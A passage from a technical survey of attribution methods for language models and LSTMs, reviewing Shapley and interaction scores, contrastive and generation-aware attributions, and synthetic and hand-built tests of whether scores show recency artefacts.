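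Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, note that if one estimates them directly from a dataset and the input's feature values are unique, every feature gets the same score. Long passages of text almost never recur, so one needs another model to estimate the values, and its errors affect the scores. Yeh and colleagues show that one can manipulate both versions by changing a model's behaviour on rare inputs, and they propose a third that accounts for both the model and the density of the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

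The marginal version is more relevant to what a language model relies on, but its scores are only as reliable as the model's behaviour on the altered texts. A positive conditional score for a distant word is not evidence that the model used that word.

### Interaction scores

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

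For the three models at the start of this section, it gives:

| Model | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | $1 - 1 - 1 + 0$ | −1 |
| Both words needed | $1 - 0 - 0 + 0$ | 1 |
| Only the near word matters | $1 - 1 - 0 + 0$ | 0 |

In longer texts, the interaction between two words depends on which other words are present, so most methods average it over many subsets of those words. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies such an average to models that control robots, treats a positive value as a sign that two inputs complement each other and a negative value as a sign of redundancy or suppression. The score alone can't distinguish redundancy from suppression, but the four outputs used to calculate it can. If the far word raises the output to 1 and the near word cancels this effect, the interaction is $0 - 0 - 1 + 0 = -1$, the same as for two redundant words.

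*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what single-word scores miss. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words individually give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but the positive sentiment comes from their combination, and masking "never" turns the model's judgement negative.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. A context of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and many more groups of three or more. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and chooses which words to mask so that it can find them without trying every group. With the published settings, this takes roughly 38,000 runs of the model for 1,000 inputs. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effect of masking random sets of words up to 20 per cent better than single-word methods did. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is designed to reduce the number of runs.

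Interactions between words also show a recency pattern. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions between pairs of words in GPT-2 and BERT. The scores fell steadily as the two words moved apart and as the pair moved away from the word being predicted. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant context more like an unordered collection of words, which fits what Khandelwal and colleagues found in LSTMs.

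However, they divided each interaction by the size of the model's whole output, not by the effects of the two words. A distant pair with little effect would therefore score low even if the words affected the output only in combination. Their measure also gives the size of an interaction but not its sign, so it does not distinguish redundant words from words that depend on each other for their effect.

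### Interactions with a known answer

Different interaction methods can give different results for the same model. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested which methods are faithful, using small networks trained on artificial languages. The networks separated valid strings from strings with one altered symbol with 100 per cent accuracy on both training and test data. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that only a network that follows the rules of the language can do this, so the rules show which symbols should interact.

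In the simplest language, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. A second language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact with the one that closes it. For each symbol, the researchers ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded where the correct partner ranked, on a scale where 1 is the top and random scores give about 0.5.

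On the simplest language, the Shapley interaction index, which averages $I_{ij}$ over subsets of the other symbols, scored 0.70 when zero embeddings replaced the missing symbols and a perfect 1.00 when the replacements came from other valid strings. Removing both symbols and recording the total change in output, which Jumelet and Zuidema call group ablation, scored 0.49 with zero embeddings and 1.00 with replacements from valid strings.

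They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further to judge whether English sentences were acceptable. Nobody knows the correct interactions in this case, so they used syntax as a stand-in and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically.

| Replacement for missing symbols or words | Brackets: group ablation | Brackets: Shapley interaction | RoBERTa: group ablation | RoBERTa: Shapley interaction |
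|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Padding token | – | – | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Bracket of the other type | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Marginal samples | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Conditional samples | 0.96 | 0.99 | – | – |

For brackets, conditional samples did better than marginal ones, even though the aim was to explain the model rather than the data. Realistic inputs can evidently matter more in practice than you would expect from the causal argument for marginal sampling. But the researchers could list every possible bracket string up to a certain length, which let them sample from the true conditional distribution, and that is impossible for English.

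No method scored close to 1 on RoBERTa, and the ranking of the replacements changed. Zero embeddings were among the worst choices for brackets but among the best for English, while group ablation with marginal samples fell from 0.94 to chance level. Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations: either success on artificial languages does not predict success on real ones, or RoBERTa relies less on syntax than they expected. Their data are not enough to distinguish the two. They use the term "Attribution Generalisation problem" to mean that a method that is faithful on a small, controlled task may not be faithful on a large language model.

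### Removing words in groups

A single score for each word cannot fully describe how the model uses the words together. Under erasure and under the nearest-first order, the far word scores 0 both when it duplicates the near word and when the model ignores it. Shapley values separate these two cases, but they give each word ½ both when either word alone is enough and when the model needs both.

Removing words together resolves this. When an attribution puts nearly all the credit on the last sentence, one can compute the target score for the full text, without the last sentence, without a distant passage, and without both. In the earlier example with log-probabilities, removing the far word leaves the score unchanged and removing the near word lowers it by 1 bit, but removing both lowers it by 4 bits. The extra 3-bit drop shows that the far word carries usable information. If it were irrelevant,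 removing both would lower the score by no more than 1 bit.

Removing words in pairs is not always enough to detect dependence. If any one of three occurrences of a name is enough to support the prediction, removing two of them doesn't change it, so every pair looks irrelevant. One has to remove all three, which means deciding beforehand which parts of the text might repeat the same information. Searching for repeated names or paraphrases is a reasonable start, and removing whole paragraphs catches repetitions within them.

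Testing a model on every subset of the input words may not show which words it uses when all of them are present. Suppose one model uses the far word only if the near word is missing, while another always uses both, and each outputs 1 if either word is present. Removing words cannot distinguish these models, because they give the same output for every subset. They differ in what they compute when both words are present, and detecting that difference requires changing the vectors inside the network.

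## Tests that change what is being explained

The attributions discussed so far mostly explain the score of one token, which mixes evidence about the token's grammar and its meaning. To separate the two, researchers can use the same model and attribution method to explain a different number.

### One prediction, several questions

Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) report that gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". "From" matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. When they explained why GPT-2 preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" stood out instead, and when they explained why it preferred "barking" to "walking", "stop" stood out.

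A contrastive attribution uses the difference between two tokens' scores as its target score. With $f_t$ for the score of the predicted token and $f_a$ for that of the alternative, the gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure become

$$A_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} (f_t - f_a) \rVert_1$$

$$A_i = \nabla_{x_i} (f_t - f_a) \cdot x_i$$

$$A_i = \big[f_t(x) - f_a(x)\big] - \big[f_t(x_{\setminus i}) - f_a(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

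The norm in the first formula sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The result is the same whether $f$ is a logit or a log-probability, because the softmax divides both tokens' exponentials by the same total, whose logarithm cancels in the subtraction.

For gradient times input and erasure, the contrastive score is the score for the predicted token minus the score for the alternative. Suppose "from" raises the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, while "dog" raises "barking" by 2 and "crying" by 0.5. An ordinary attribution of "barking" gives "from" 4 and "dog" 2, while the contrastive attribution gives them 0 and 1.5. The direct residual path also contributes less, since it now adds only the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors to the last word's gradient.

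The subtraction also removes errors that affect both tokens equally. If the method added 4 points to the last word whatever the target, the contrastive scores in this example would not change. So a recency peak that disappears under contrast had nothing to do with the choice between these two words, but it could have been either genuine evidence for both or an estimator artefact. A contrast that the last word should decide, such as "barking" against "bark", can help distinguish these possibilities. If "from" scores highly there, a constant bonus for the last position cannot be the reason.

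### Where contrast moves the credit

Yin and Neubig tested contrast on many sentences using BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs, one acceptable and one unacceptable, that differ in one respect. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the unacceptable "Many teenagers were helping herself", where the deciding word is "teenagers". They wrote rules to find the deciding word automatically and reported results for eleven of BLiMP's 67 sets, each with 1,000 pairs. The models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion.

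Three measures were used to test how well the attributions matched the deciding words: the total score on those words, the number of words to check, from the highest score down, before reaching a deciding word, and the mean reciprocal rank. The reciprocal rank is 1 if a deciding word has the highest score, 1/2 if the first deciding word comes second, and so on. It is then averaged over sentences. Random scores can do well on mean reciprocal rank when the context is only a few words long.

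The appendix gives these mean reciprocal ranks for gradient times input:

| Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | Mean distance to deciding word | Random scores | GPT-2: ordinary, contrastive | GPT-Neo: ordinary, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lifting this mouse / mice | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98, 0.51 | 0.42, 0.37 |
| praises those lucky guys / guy | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.36, 0.34 |
| Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.50, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.78 |
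| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.43, 0.59 |

In GPT-2, contrastive attributions scored higher than non-contrastive ones in all seven sets where the deciding word was on average at least two words back, and lower in the four where it was usually the last word. Yin and Neubig found that the gain grew with distance for most methods, and infer that contrastive attributions better capture decisions that need longer context.

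Part of this trend comes from the losses at distance 1. A method that always ranked the last word first would get a perfect score there without using any information about the sentence. Ordinary gradient times input scores 0.98 at distance 1 but below chance at distance 2, so its success at distance 1 seems to reflect recency bias.

The last word should also be enough to determine the contrast in the "mouse" set, since "this" requires a singular noun. Yet contrastive attribution lowered the score for "this" almost to chance. Unless contrastive gradient times input is itself unreliable, most of the ordinary attribution to "this" had little to do with the noun's number. It may have reflected that a noun comes next, or a bias toward the last position.

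The results differed for GPT-Neo, where gradient times input did not favour the last word even without contrast, and adding contrast lowered the score in eight of the eleven sets. With erasure, contrast raised GPT-Neo's score in nine sets, including gains of 0.27 and 0.21 where the deciding word was the last one. So gradient times input does not favour the last word in every model, and contrast does not always move credit to more distant words.

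A contrastive attribution also depends on which alternative the target word is compared with. Yin and Neubig took frequent words as targets, compared each with 10,000 possible alternatives, and grouped the alternatives that led to similar attributions. For "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine pronouns. This suggests that the kind of difference between the two words often matters more than the exact alternative.

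### Tracing the logit difference through the layers

Gradients and erasure treat the model as a single function. Ferrando and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, instead divide the logit difference itself among the words, using their split of the attention outputs by position. For each layer, the procedure is:

1. Take what the attention heads add to the last position, split by the position it came from.
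2. Multiply each part by $u_t - u_a$, the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two candidate words. The result is how much that part changes the logit difference.
3. Divide this amount among the input words in proportion to their shares of the vector that the part came from.

Adding up the amounts over all layers gives the score of input word $s$:

$$A_s = \sum_{l} \sum_{j} m_{j,s}^{l-1}\; T_{n,j}^l\big(x_j^{l-1}\big)\,(u_t - u_a)$$

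Here $m_{j,s}^{l-1}$ is the share of word $s$ in the vector at position $j$ when it enters layer $l$. A simpler version, called Logit, assumes that each vector still comes entirely from the word at its position. The full version, ALTI-Logit, calculates the shares as attention rollout does, but uses estimated contributions between vectors instead of raw attention weights.

The sum covers only what attention adds. It leaves out the direct residual path, which by design removes one source of credit for the last word. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, although Ferrando and colleagues found that these help with the same decisions. For instance, one feed-forward component in GPT-2 Small raised the scores of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". The method does not credit such effects to any word.

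They tested six models, including GPT-2 in three sizes, on nine of the eleven BLiMP sets and two further tasks. One was subject–verb agreement with nouns of the opposite number in between. The other was indirect-object identification, where a model has to complete a sentence like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with "Evelyn". All the methods in this table are contrastive, and the model is the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2:

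| Task | Mean distance | Random | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Erasure | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| The same, with an adjective between | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Verb agreement, BLiMP | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Verb agreement, nearest set | 8 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
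| Verb agreement, farthest set | 16.4 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Indirect object | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Logit did best when the deciding word was one or two words back, and ALTI-Logit did best on agreement over longer distances. This makes sense if information from distant words often reaches the last position through the vectors of words in between, because Logit attributes the prediction to those words instead. But gradient norm beat both methods on two BLiMP sets, scoring 0.72 against 0.51 for ALTI-Logit on the one where a verb required an animate noun.

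Small gaps in such tables probably mean little. Yin and Neubig report 0.86 for contrastive gradient times input on the "themselves" set, while Ferrando and colleagues report 0.66, although both used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The papers also give slightly different distances to the deciding words, so they may have prepared the sentences differently.

### Contrast on real failures

BLiMP provides a suitable alternative for every prediction, but ordinary model output does not. Tan, Zhang and colleagues looked for alternatives in 926 failures by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026). The failures came from instruction-following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and inputs for the agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

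For each failure, four language models proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for a substitute token at that point that would put the model back on a correct path. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the substitute's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

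Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, from 17 per cent for agent tasks to 41 per cent for mathematics. Tan and colleagues attributed the logit differences with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the output layer by layer, dividing each quantity among the inputs that produced it. They conclude that the attributions were informative for only some failures. The strict selection makes it clear what each attribution should explain, but it leaves out failures that no single token would repair. For example, when a model ignores an instruction throughout a long answer, there may be no single token that contrastive attribution could usefully explain.

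### The plausibility objection

The grammatical tests give an attribution a higher score if it picks the word that determines the right answer in English, but a model may use another cue to reach that answer. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the tests count "sketch" as the correct word, although the article "A" also shows that the subject is singular. If the model relied on the article, a faithful attribution would get a low score.

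Ferrando and colleagues dropped two BLiMP sets because many of the sentences contained words like "many" or "most" that also reveal the number of the subject. Another set has a different problem. It contrasts "Even these trucks have often slowed" with a version that has "ever" instead of "often". "Ever" is unacceptable because no word like "not" comes before it, but attribution methods can't score a missing word, and the rule marks "Even" instead.

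*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a program that learns from human explanations to write explanations of a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound convincing, but nothing ensures that they describe the model. Choosing an attribution method because it agrees with grammar carries a similar risk, since a method that just highlighted subjects before verbs would do very well.

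Some of the evidence concerns the model's behavior as well as grammar. Ferrando and colleagues found that the deciding words contributed less to the logit difference when the model preferred the unacceptable word. A faithful method should show this, but the result is partly arithmetic, because these contributions are terms in the sum that determines which word the model prefers.

Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. The students were right 61 per cent of the time without an attribution, 64 per cent with ordinary gradient times input and 66 per cent with the contrastive version. By design, GPT-2 had given the wrong word a higher probability in half of the examples. On those, the students were right 48 per cent of the time without an attribution and 52 per cent with a contrastive one, both close to chance. The attributions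 therefore gave little help when students could not guess GPT-2's choice from their knowledge of English alone.

Answering the objection requires changing the suspected cues separately. Replacing "A" with "The" in the example removes the article's information about number but keeps "sketch". If the preference for "doesn't" over "don't" weakens, the model was using the article. One can then replace "sketch" with "sketches" after "The" and compare the sizes of the two changes in preference with the attribution scores. Replacement tests have their own difficulties. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every test of it relies on a proxy and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

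### When the nearest words are the model's own

When a model writes a reply, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one. The words nearest to a prediction are therefore usually the model's own, so attributions that favor recent words credit what the model has already written.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until one specifies the question. What he calls an attribution contract consists of five choices: the score to attribute, what to hold fixed, which output to explain, the process that generates it, and which tokens can receive credit. Three contracts cover the common cases for models that write from left to right:

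| Question | Score | Can receive credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this token next? | Log-probability of the token | Prompt and earlier output | Nothing |
| What in the prompt explains this token, given the output so far? | Log-probability of the token | Prompt | Earlier output |
| What in the prompt explains the whole reply? | Sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens | Prompt | The reply |

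Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Under the first contract, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict what kind of word comes next. Under the second, the credit goes mainly to "black". The score used by Shilpika and colleagues concerns the probability of a complete response, so it fits the third contract. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, the task also determines which tokens can receive credit, and attribution to a given context is a separate task from attribution to a model's own reasoning.

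The model still receives fixed tokens at their actual values, but the attribution method does not vary them. In integrated gradients, one can fix a token by using its own embedding as its baseline. Fixed tokens then get scores of zero, and the scores of the prompt tokens add up to the prompt's contribution given the output so far.

Nguyen calls reading an attribution of the first kind as an account of the prompt's influence the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and an attribution gives most of the credit for the invented word to the preceding words of the summary. The attribution shows only which tokens helped to predict the next one, so a passage in the source document may still have caused the error. Someone who concludes that the document played no part would try to fix how the model generates text and could overlook that passage.

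He measured the effect with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The model answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. On average, 29 per cent of the absolute attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25 per cent to the question and 10 per cent to the system prompt. The remaining 36 per cent went to the chat-format markers, especially the first one.

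Holding the earlier output fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens. Switching the target from the logit to the log-probability changed the ranking about as much, with a correlation of 0.57.

The percentages are rough because the integrated gradients scores on this model did not sum to the change in the logit, as they should. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap was 47 per cent of that change. It fell to 17 per cent when Nguyen kept the choice of experts fixed along the path. The rankings were still informative, since removing tokens in order of their scores lowered the logit faster than removing them at random for 91 per cent of the predictions.

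An attribution can underrate the prompt even when the output is held fixed. Suppose a model answers "In which country was Curie born?" with "Warsaw, Poland". Once "Warsaw" is in the context, the model can predict "Poland" almost as well without "Curie". An attribution that holds "Warsaw" fixed therefore gives "Curie" little credit, even though the model produced "Warsaw" only because the prompt contained "Curie".

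### Passing credit back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by passing the credit of generated tokens back to whatever produced them. Their method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that scores single predictions:

1. Attribute every generated token to all the tokens before it, in the prompt and in the output.
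2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
3. Pass each generated token's share on to the tokens that it depends on, in proportion to their scores, until all the credit is on the prompt.

In the Curie example, suppose "Poland" gets 0.7 of its credit from "Warsaw", 0.2 from "country" and 0.1 from "Curie", while "Warsaw" gets 0.8 from "Curie" and 0.2 from "country". Dropping the generated word "Warsaw" leaves "country" ahead of "Curie", 0.2 to 0.1. CAGE gives "Curie" $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66$ and "country" $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.34$.

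With longer outputs, credit can pass through many generated tokens. If $A$ is the matrix of scores from step 2, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, the total over all routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series stops after finitely many terms because credit only ever moves to earlier tokens.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with a baseline that adds up only the prompt's direct scores. They scored whole sentences, using five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. With sentence erasure on Qwen 3 4B, CAGE raised coverage from 0.19 to 0.44.

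This measure rewards evenly spread scores, whether or not they are informative. If a problem has four relevant sentences with three irrelevant ones between them, equal scores for all seven would be 0.14 each, above the lower limit of 0.125. An attribution made without using the model would therefore achieve perfect coverage. Passing credit through several sentences may well even out the scores, which could explain some of the improvement.

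Walker and Ewetz also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets. The average improvement was 16 per cent on the arithmetic problems and 11 per cent on the other two datasets, where the models had to list facts from the prompt or answer questions in several steps. This is better evidence, because a completely even attribution gives no useful order for removal. But some of the improvements were tiny, such as a change from 0.185 to 0.184.

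Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation. It assumes that a generated word passes on its credit in the same proportions whatever the later prediction used the word for. But a word can depend on one part of the prompt for its meaning and another for its grammatical form. If "Poland" depends only on the meaning of "Warsaw", words that only raised the probability of a place name should not get a share of that credit. Contrastive scores could separate these two kinds of dependence, but they would require a suitable alternative for every generated token.

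CAGE also inherits any recency artefact in the method it builds on. If that method always gave all the credit to the token just before the prediction, CAGE would pass the credit back through the output one token at a time and leave all of it on the last token of the prompt. Prompts often end with the question, so the result could look sensible even though it contained no information about the model.

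## Tasks built so that the right attribution is known

A researcher can use grammar to identify which word should decide between "doesn't" and "don't", but the model may have used a different one. Constructed tasks avoid this problem by controlling where the useful information is. The researcher puts it in a chosen place, checks that the model performs well, then moves it and sees whether the high attribution scores move too. If the useful inputs are in the middle of a sequence and the high scores stay at the end, the attribution is wrong, provided that the model could not have succeeded without those inputs.

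### Why gradients fade in recurrent networks

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used such tasks to study LSTMs. Their attribution was the absolute value of the gradient, which tended to be large only for the last few inputs. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler recurrent network, which keeps a single number $h_t$ and updates it at each step:

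$$h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1} + u\,x_t)$$

The output depends on the final value $h_T$. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change to an earlier input is

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = u\,(1 - h_t^2) \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} w\,(1 - h_i^2)$$

The product has one factor for every step between the input and the end. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient falls to 35 per cent of its initial size after 10 steps and to 0.5 per cent after 50.

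An LSTM controls its memory $c_t$ with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new content $\tilde c_t$, and the output gate $o_t$ scales the result:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Earlier inputs can also act through the gates, but Ismail and colleagues argue that this influence dies out if the recurrent weights are small enough. What remains is the direct route through the memory:

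$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} \approx o_T\,\big(1 - \tanh^2 c_T\big) \left(\prod_{i=t+1}^{T} f_i\right) \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The forget gates therefore determine how fast the gradient fades. With gates at 0.99, 61 per cent of it remains after 50 steps. The published derivation overstates the speed of fading because it also multiplies by the output gate and the tanh slope at every step, although on this route they act only once, at the end.

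A faded gradient can be accurate. If the memory follows $c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + x_t$, an input from 50 steps ago contributes only 0.5 per cent of its value to the final memory. The network relies on recent inputs, so the low score is correct.

In the network $c_t = \tanh(3\,c_{t-1} + x_t)$, the memory $c_t$ starts at 0. If the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0, the memory goes to 0.76, then 0.98, and then stays close to 0.995. If the first input is −1 instead, it stays close to −0.995. The memory therefore keeps the sign of the first input indefinitely. But tanh is almost flat at these values, so each further step multiplies the gradient with respect to the first input by about 0.03, and after ten steps the gradient is below one trillionth. Erasing the first input would still change the final memory from 0.995 to 0.

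Integrated gradients should give the first input the full 0.995, because the scores have to add up to the change in output. But nearly all of that change happens in the first thousandth of the path from the baseline, so a calculation that samples the path at 50 evenly spaced points could easily miss it.

### Moving the informative block

Ismail and colleagues generated sequences of 100 steps with 100 features at each step, filled with Gaussian noise of variance 1. To create two classes, they added 1 to certain features in one class and subtracted 1 from them in the other, but only during a block of steps. The block covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They then trained networks to tell the classes apart and compared the gradient map $R$ with the input:

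$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The sums include the noise outside the block, so even a map that marked the block perfectly would score below 1. The values are still useful for comparing positions.

| Network | Early block: overlap, accuracy | Middle block: overlap, accuracy | Late block: overlap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000, 53% | 0.000, 99% | 0.019, 100% |
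| LSTM that averages its states over all steps | 0.007, 100% | 0.038, 100% | 0.033, 100% |
| LSTM with self-attention over its states | 0.048, 100% | 0.048, 100% | 0.045, 100% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103, 100% | 0.124, 100% | 0.110, 100% |

The LSTM's gradient map missed the early block completely, but this is weak evidence against the gradients because the network, at 53 per cent accuracy, had hardly learned to use that block. A faithful attribution should have missed it too. The middle block is a better test. The LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of those sequences correctly, which is impossible without using the block, yet the overlap was still zero to three decimals. The network that averaged its states is also informative, because it learned all three tasks and its overlap was still much lower for the early block than for the others.

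The overlaps could also be low because the network uses only the last few steps of the middle block, in which case a faithful map would leave most of the block blank. Averaging $n$ informative values gives an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, so five of the block's 40 or more values are enough for 98.7 per cent. But a faithful map would still mark those few steps, and the LSTM's map showed importance only in the noise at the end of the sequence.

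Ismail and colleagues found the same pattern in brain scans. They trained networks to recognise which task a person was performing from a series of scans that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it contained no usable information about the task. Yet more than 70 per cent of the LSTM's top-scoring features came from the rest period. Removing the top 10 per cent of features by the LSTM's own scores lowered its accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing the features that scored highest in the network with input-cell attention lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent. The LSTM evidently used features that its own gradient-based scores ranked too low.

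At every step, input-cell attention gives the LSTM a weighted combination of all inputs so far instead of only the current one, which creates a short route from each input to the output. When the researchers applied it only to the last ten steps, the attribution scores extended further back than in a plain LSTM but still faded.

The derivation does not carry over directly to transformers. In a decoder, attention can reach any earlier token in one step, so the number of factors in the gradient depends on the number of layers, not on the distance between tokens. The overlap for the LSTM with self-attention over its states hardly changed with position, which supports this. But transformers can have flat regions too. When an attention head gives one token a weight of 0.999, small changes to the attention scores barely alter the weights, although replacing that token might completely change where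 the head attends. Recurrent language models such as Mamba are closer to the LSTM.

### Training a network to have clearer gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, changed the network's training and left the attribution method alone. At each training step, their procedure computes the gradients for an input $X$ and replaces the features with the lowest gradients by random values, which gives a masked input $\tilde X$. The network then minimises

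$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The second term penalises the network if masking those features changes its output. A network that used features with low gradients would therefore have to rely on them less or give them larger gradients.

They repeated the experiment with early, middle and late blocks. In an ordinarily trained LSTM, the gradients identified the informative features better when those features came later, but after guided training they showed no such bias. Fading gradients are therefore not inevitable in an LSTM, because some weights avoid them.

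The improvement did not appear in every test. On ten synthetic datasets that varied more than the position of a block, they measured precision, the proportion of high-scoring features that were informative. With plain gradients, the LSTM's precision was 0.113 below that of random scores after ordinary training and 0.119 below after guided training. Transformers gained little or nothing, and their precision with integrated gradients fell from 0.061 to 0.044 above random.

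Like any retraining, guided training produces a new model, so it can't be used to explain an existing one. It also slowed training on a standard set of small images, from 24 seconds per pass through the training data to about 75.

### Networks with hand-set weights

A trained network's high accuracy shows that some of the informative inputs matter, but not how the network uses them. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand instead of training them, so that each carried out a known procedure without errors. Hao then applied erasure with zero vectors, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to these networks.

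In one task, the network reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d and decides whether it contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. The string "aacb" qualifies because an a comes before the b, and the c is irrelevant. Hao built two networks for this task. The first counts letters and completed pairs. The second simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to the next letter.

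On the automaton network, the gradient, gradient times input and relevance propagation gave a non-zero score only to the last letter. In "aacb", for example, only b gets a non-zero score, even though replacing both a's with c's would change the network's answer, because "cccb" contains none of the pairs. This recency pattern is as strong as possible, and it is certainly an artefact of the estimators.

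The LSTM derivation helps explain the result. The forget gate in this network clears the memory at every step, so the product of forget gates is zero. Information about earlier letters can pass only through the network's previous output, probably through units that are almost fully on or off and therefore have slopes close to zero.

Erasure also failed on this network, for a different reason. Replacing a letter with a zero vector returns the automaton to its starting state, so the network forgets every letter before that point as well. The score is non-zero exactly when the text after the erased letter would get a different answer from the full string:

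1. Erasing the first a of "aacb" leaves "acb", which still contains "ab". The score is zero.
2. Erasing the second a leaves "cb", which contains none of the pairs. The score is non-zero.
3. Erasing c leaves "b", and erasing b leaves nothing. Both scores are non-zero.

The irrelevant c therefore gets credit and the first a does not. For any string that contains a pair, the letters with non-zero scores form an unbroken run to the end, because if the text after one letter contains no pair, neither does the text after any later letter. Erasure can thus produce a recency pattern even though it uses no gradients, because its baseline has a special effect on the network. Removing c from the string would leave "aab", and c would correctly score zero.

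To compare the methods quantitatively, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until no pair was left. Lower values are better:

| Method | Letters removed, counting network | Letters removed, automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 62% | 53% |
| Gradient | 98% | 96% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| Relevance propagation | 64% | 96% |
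| Random order | 96% | 96% |
| Best possible order | 43% | 43% |

Both networks give the same answer for every string, but integrated gradients did nearly as well as possible on one and no better than chance on the other. A method's success on one model is limited evidence that it will work on another, even if the two models behave alike. Hao points out that in practice nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network carries out.

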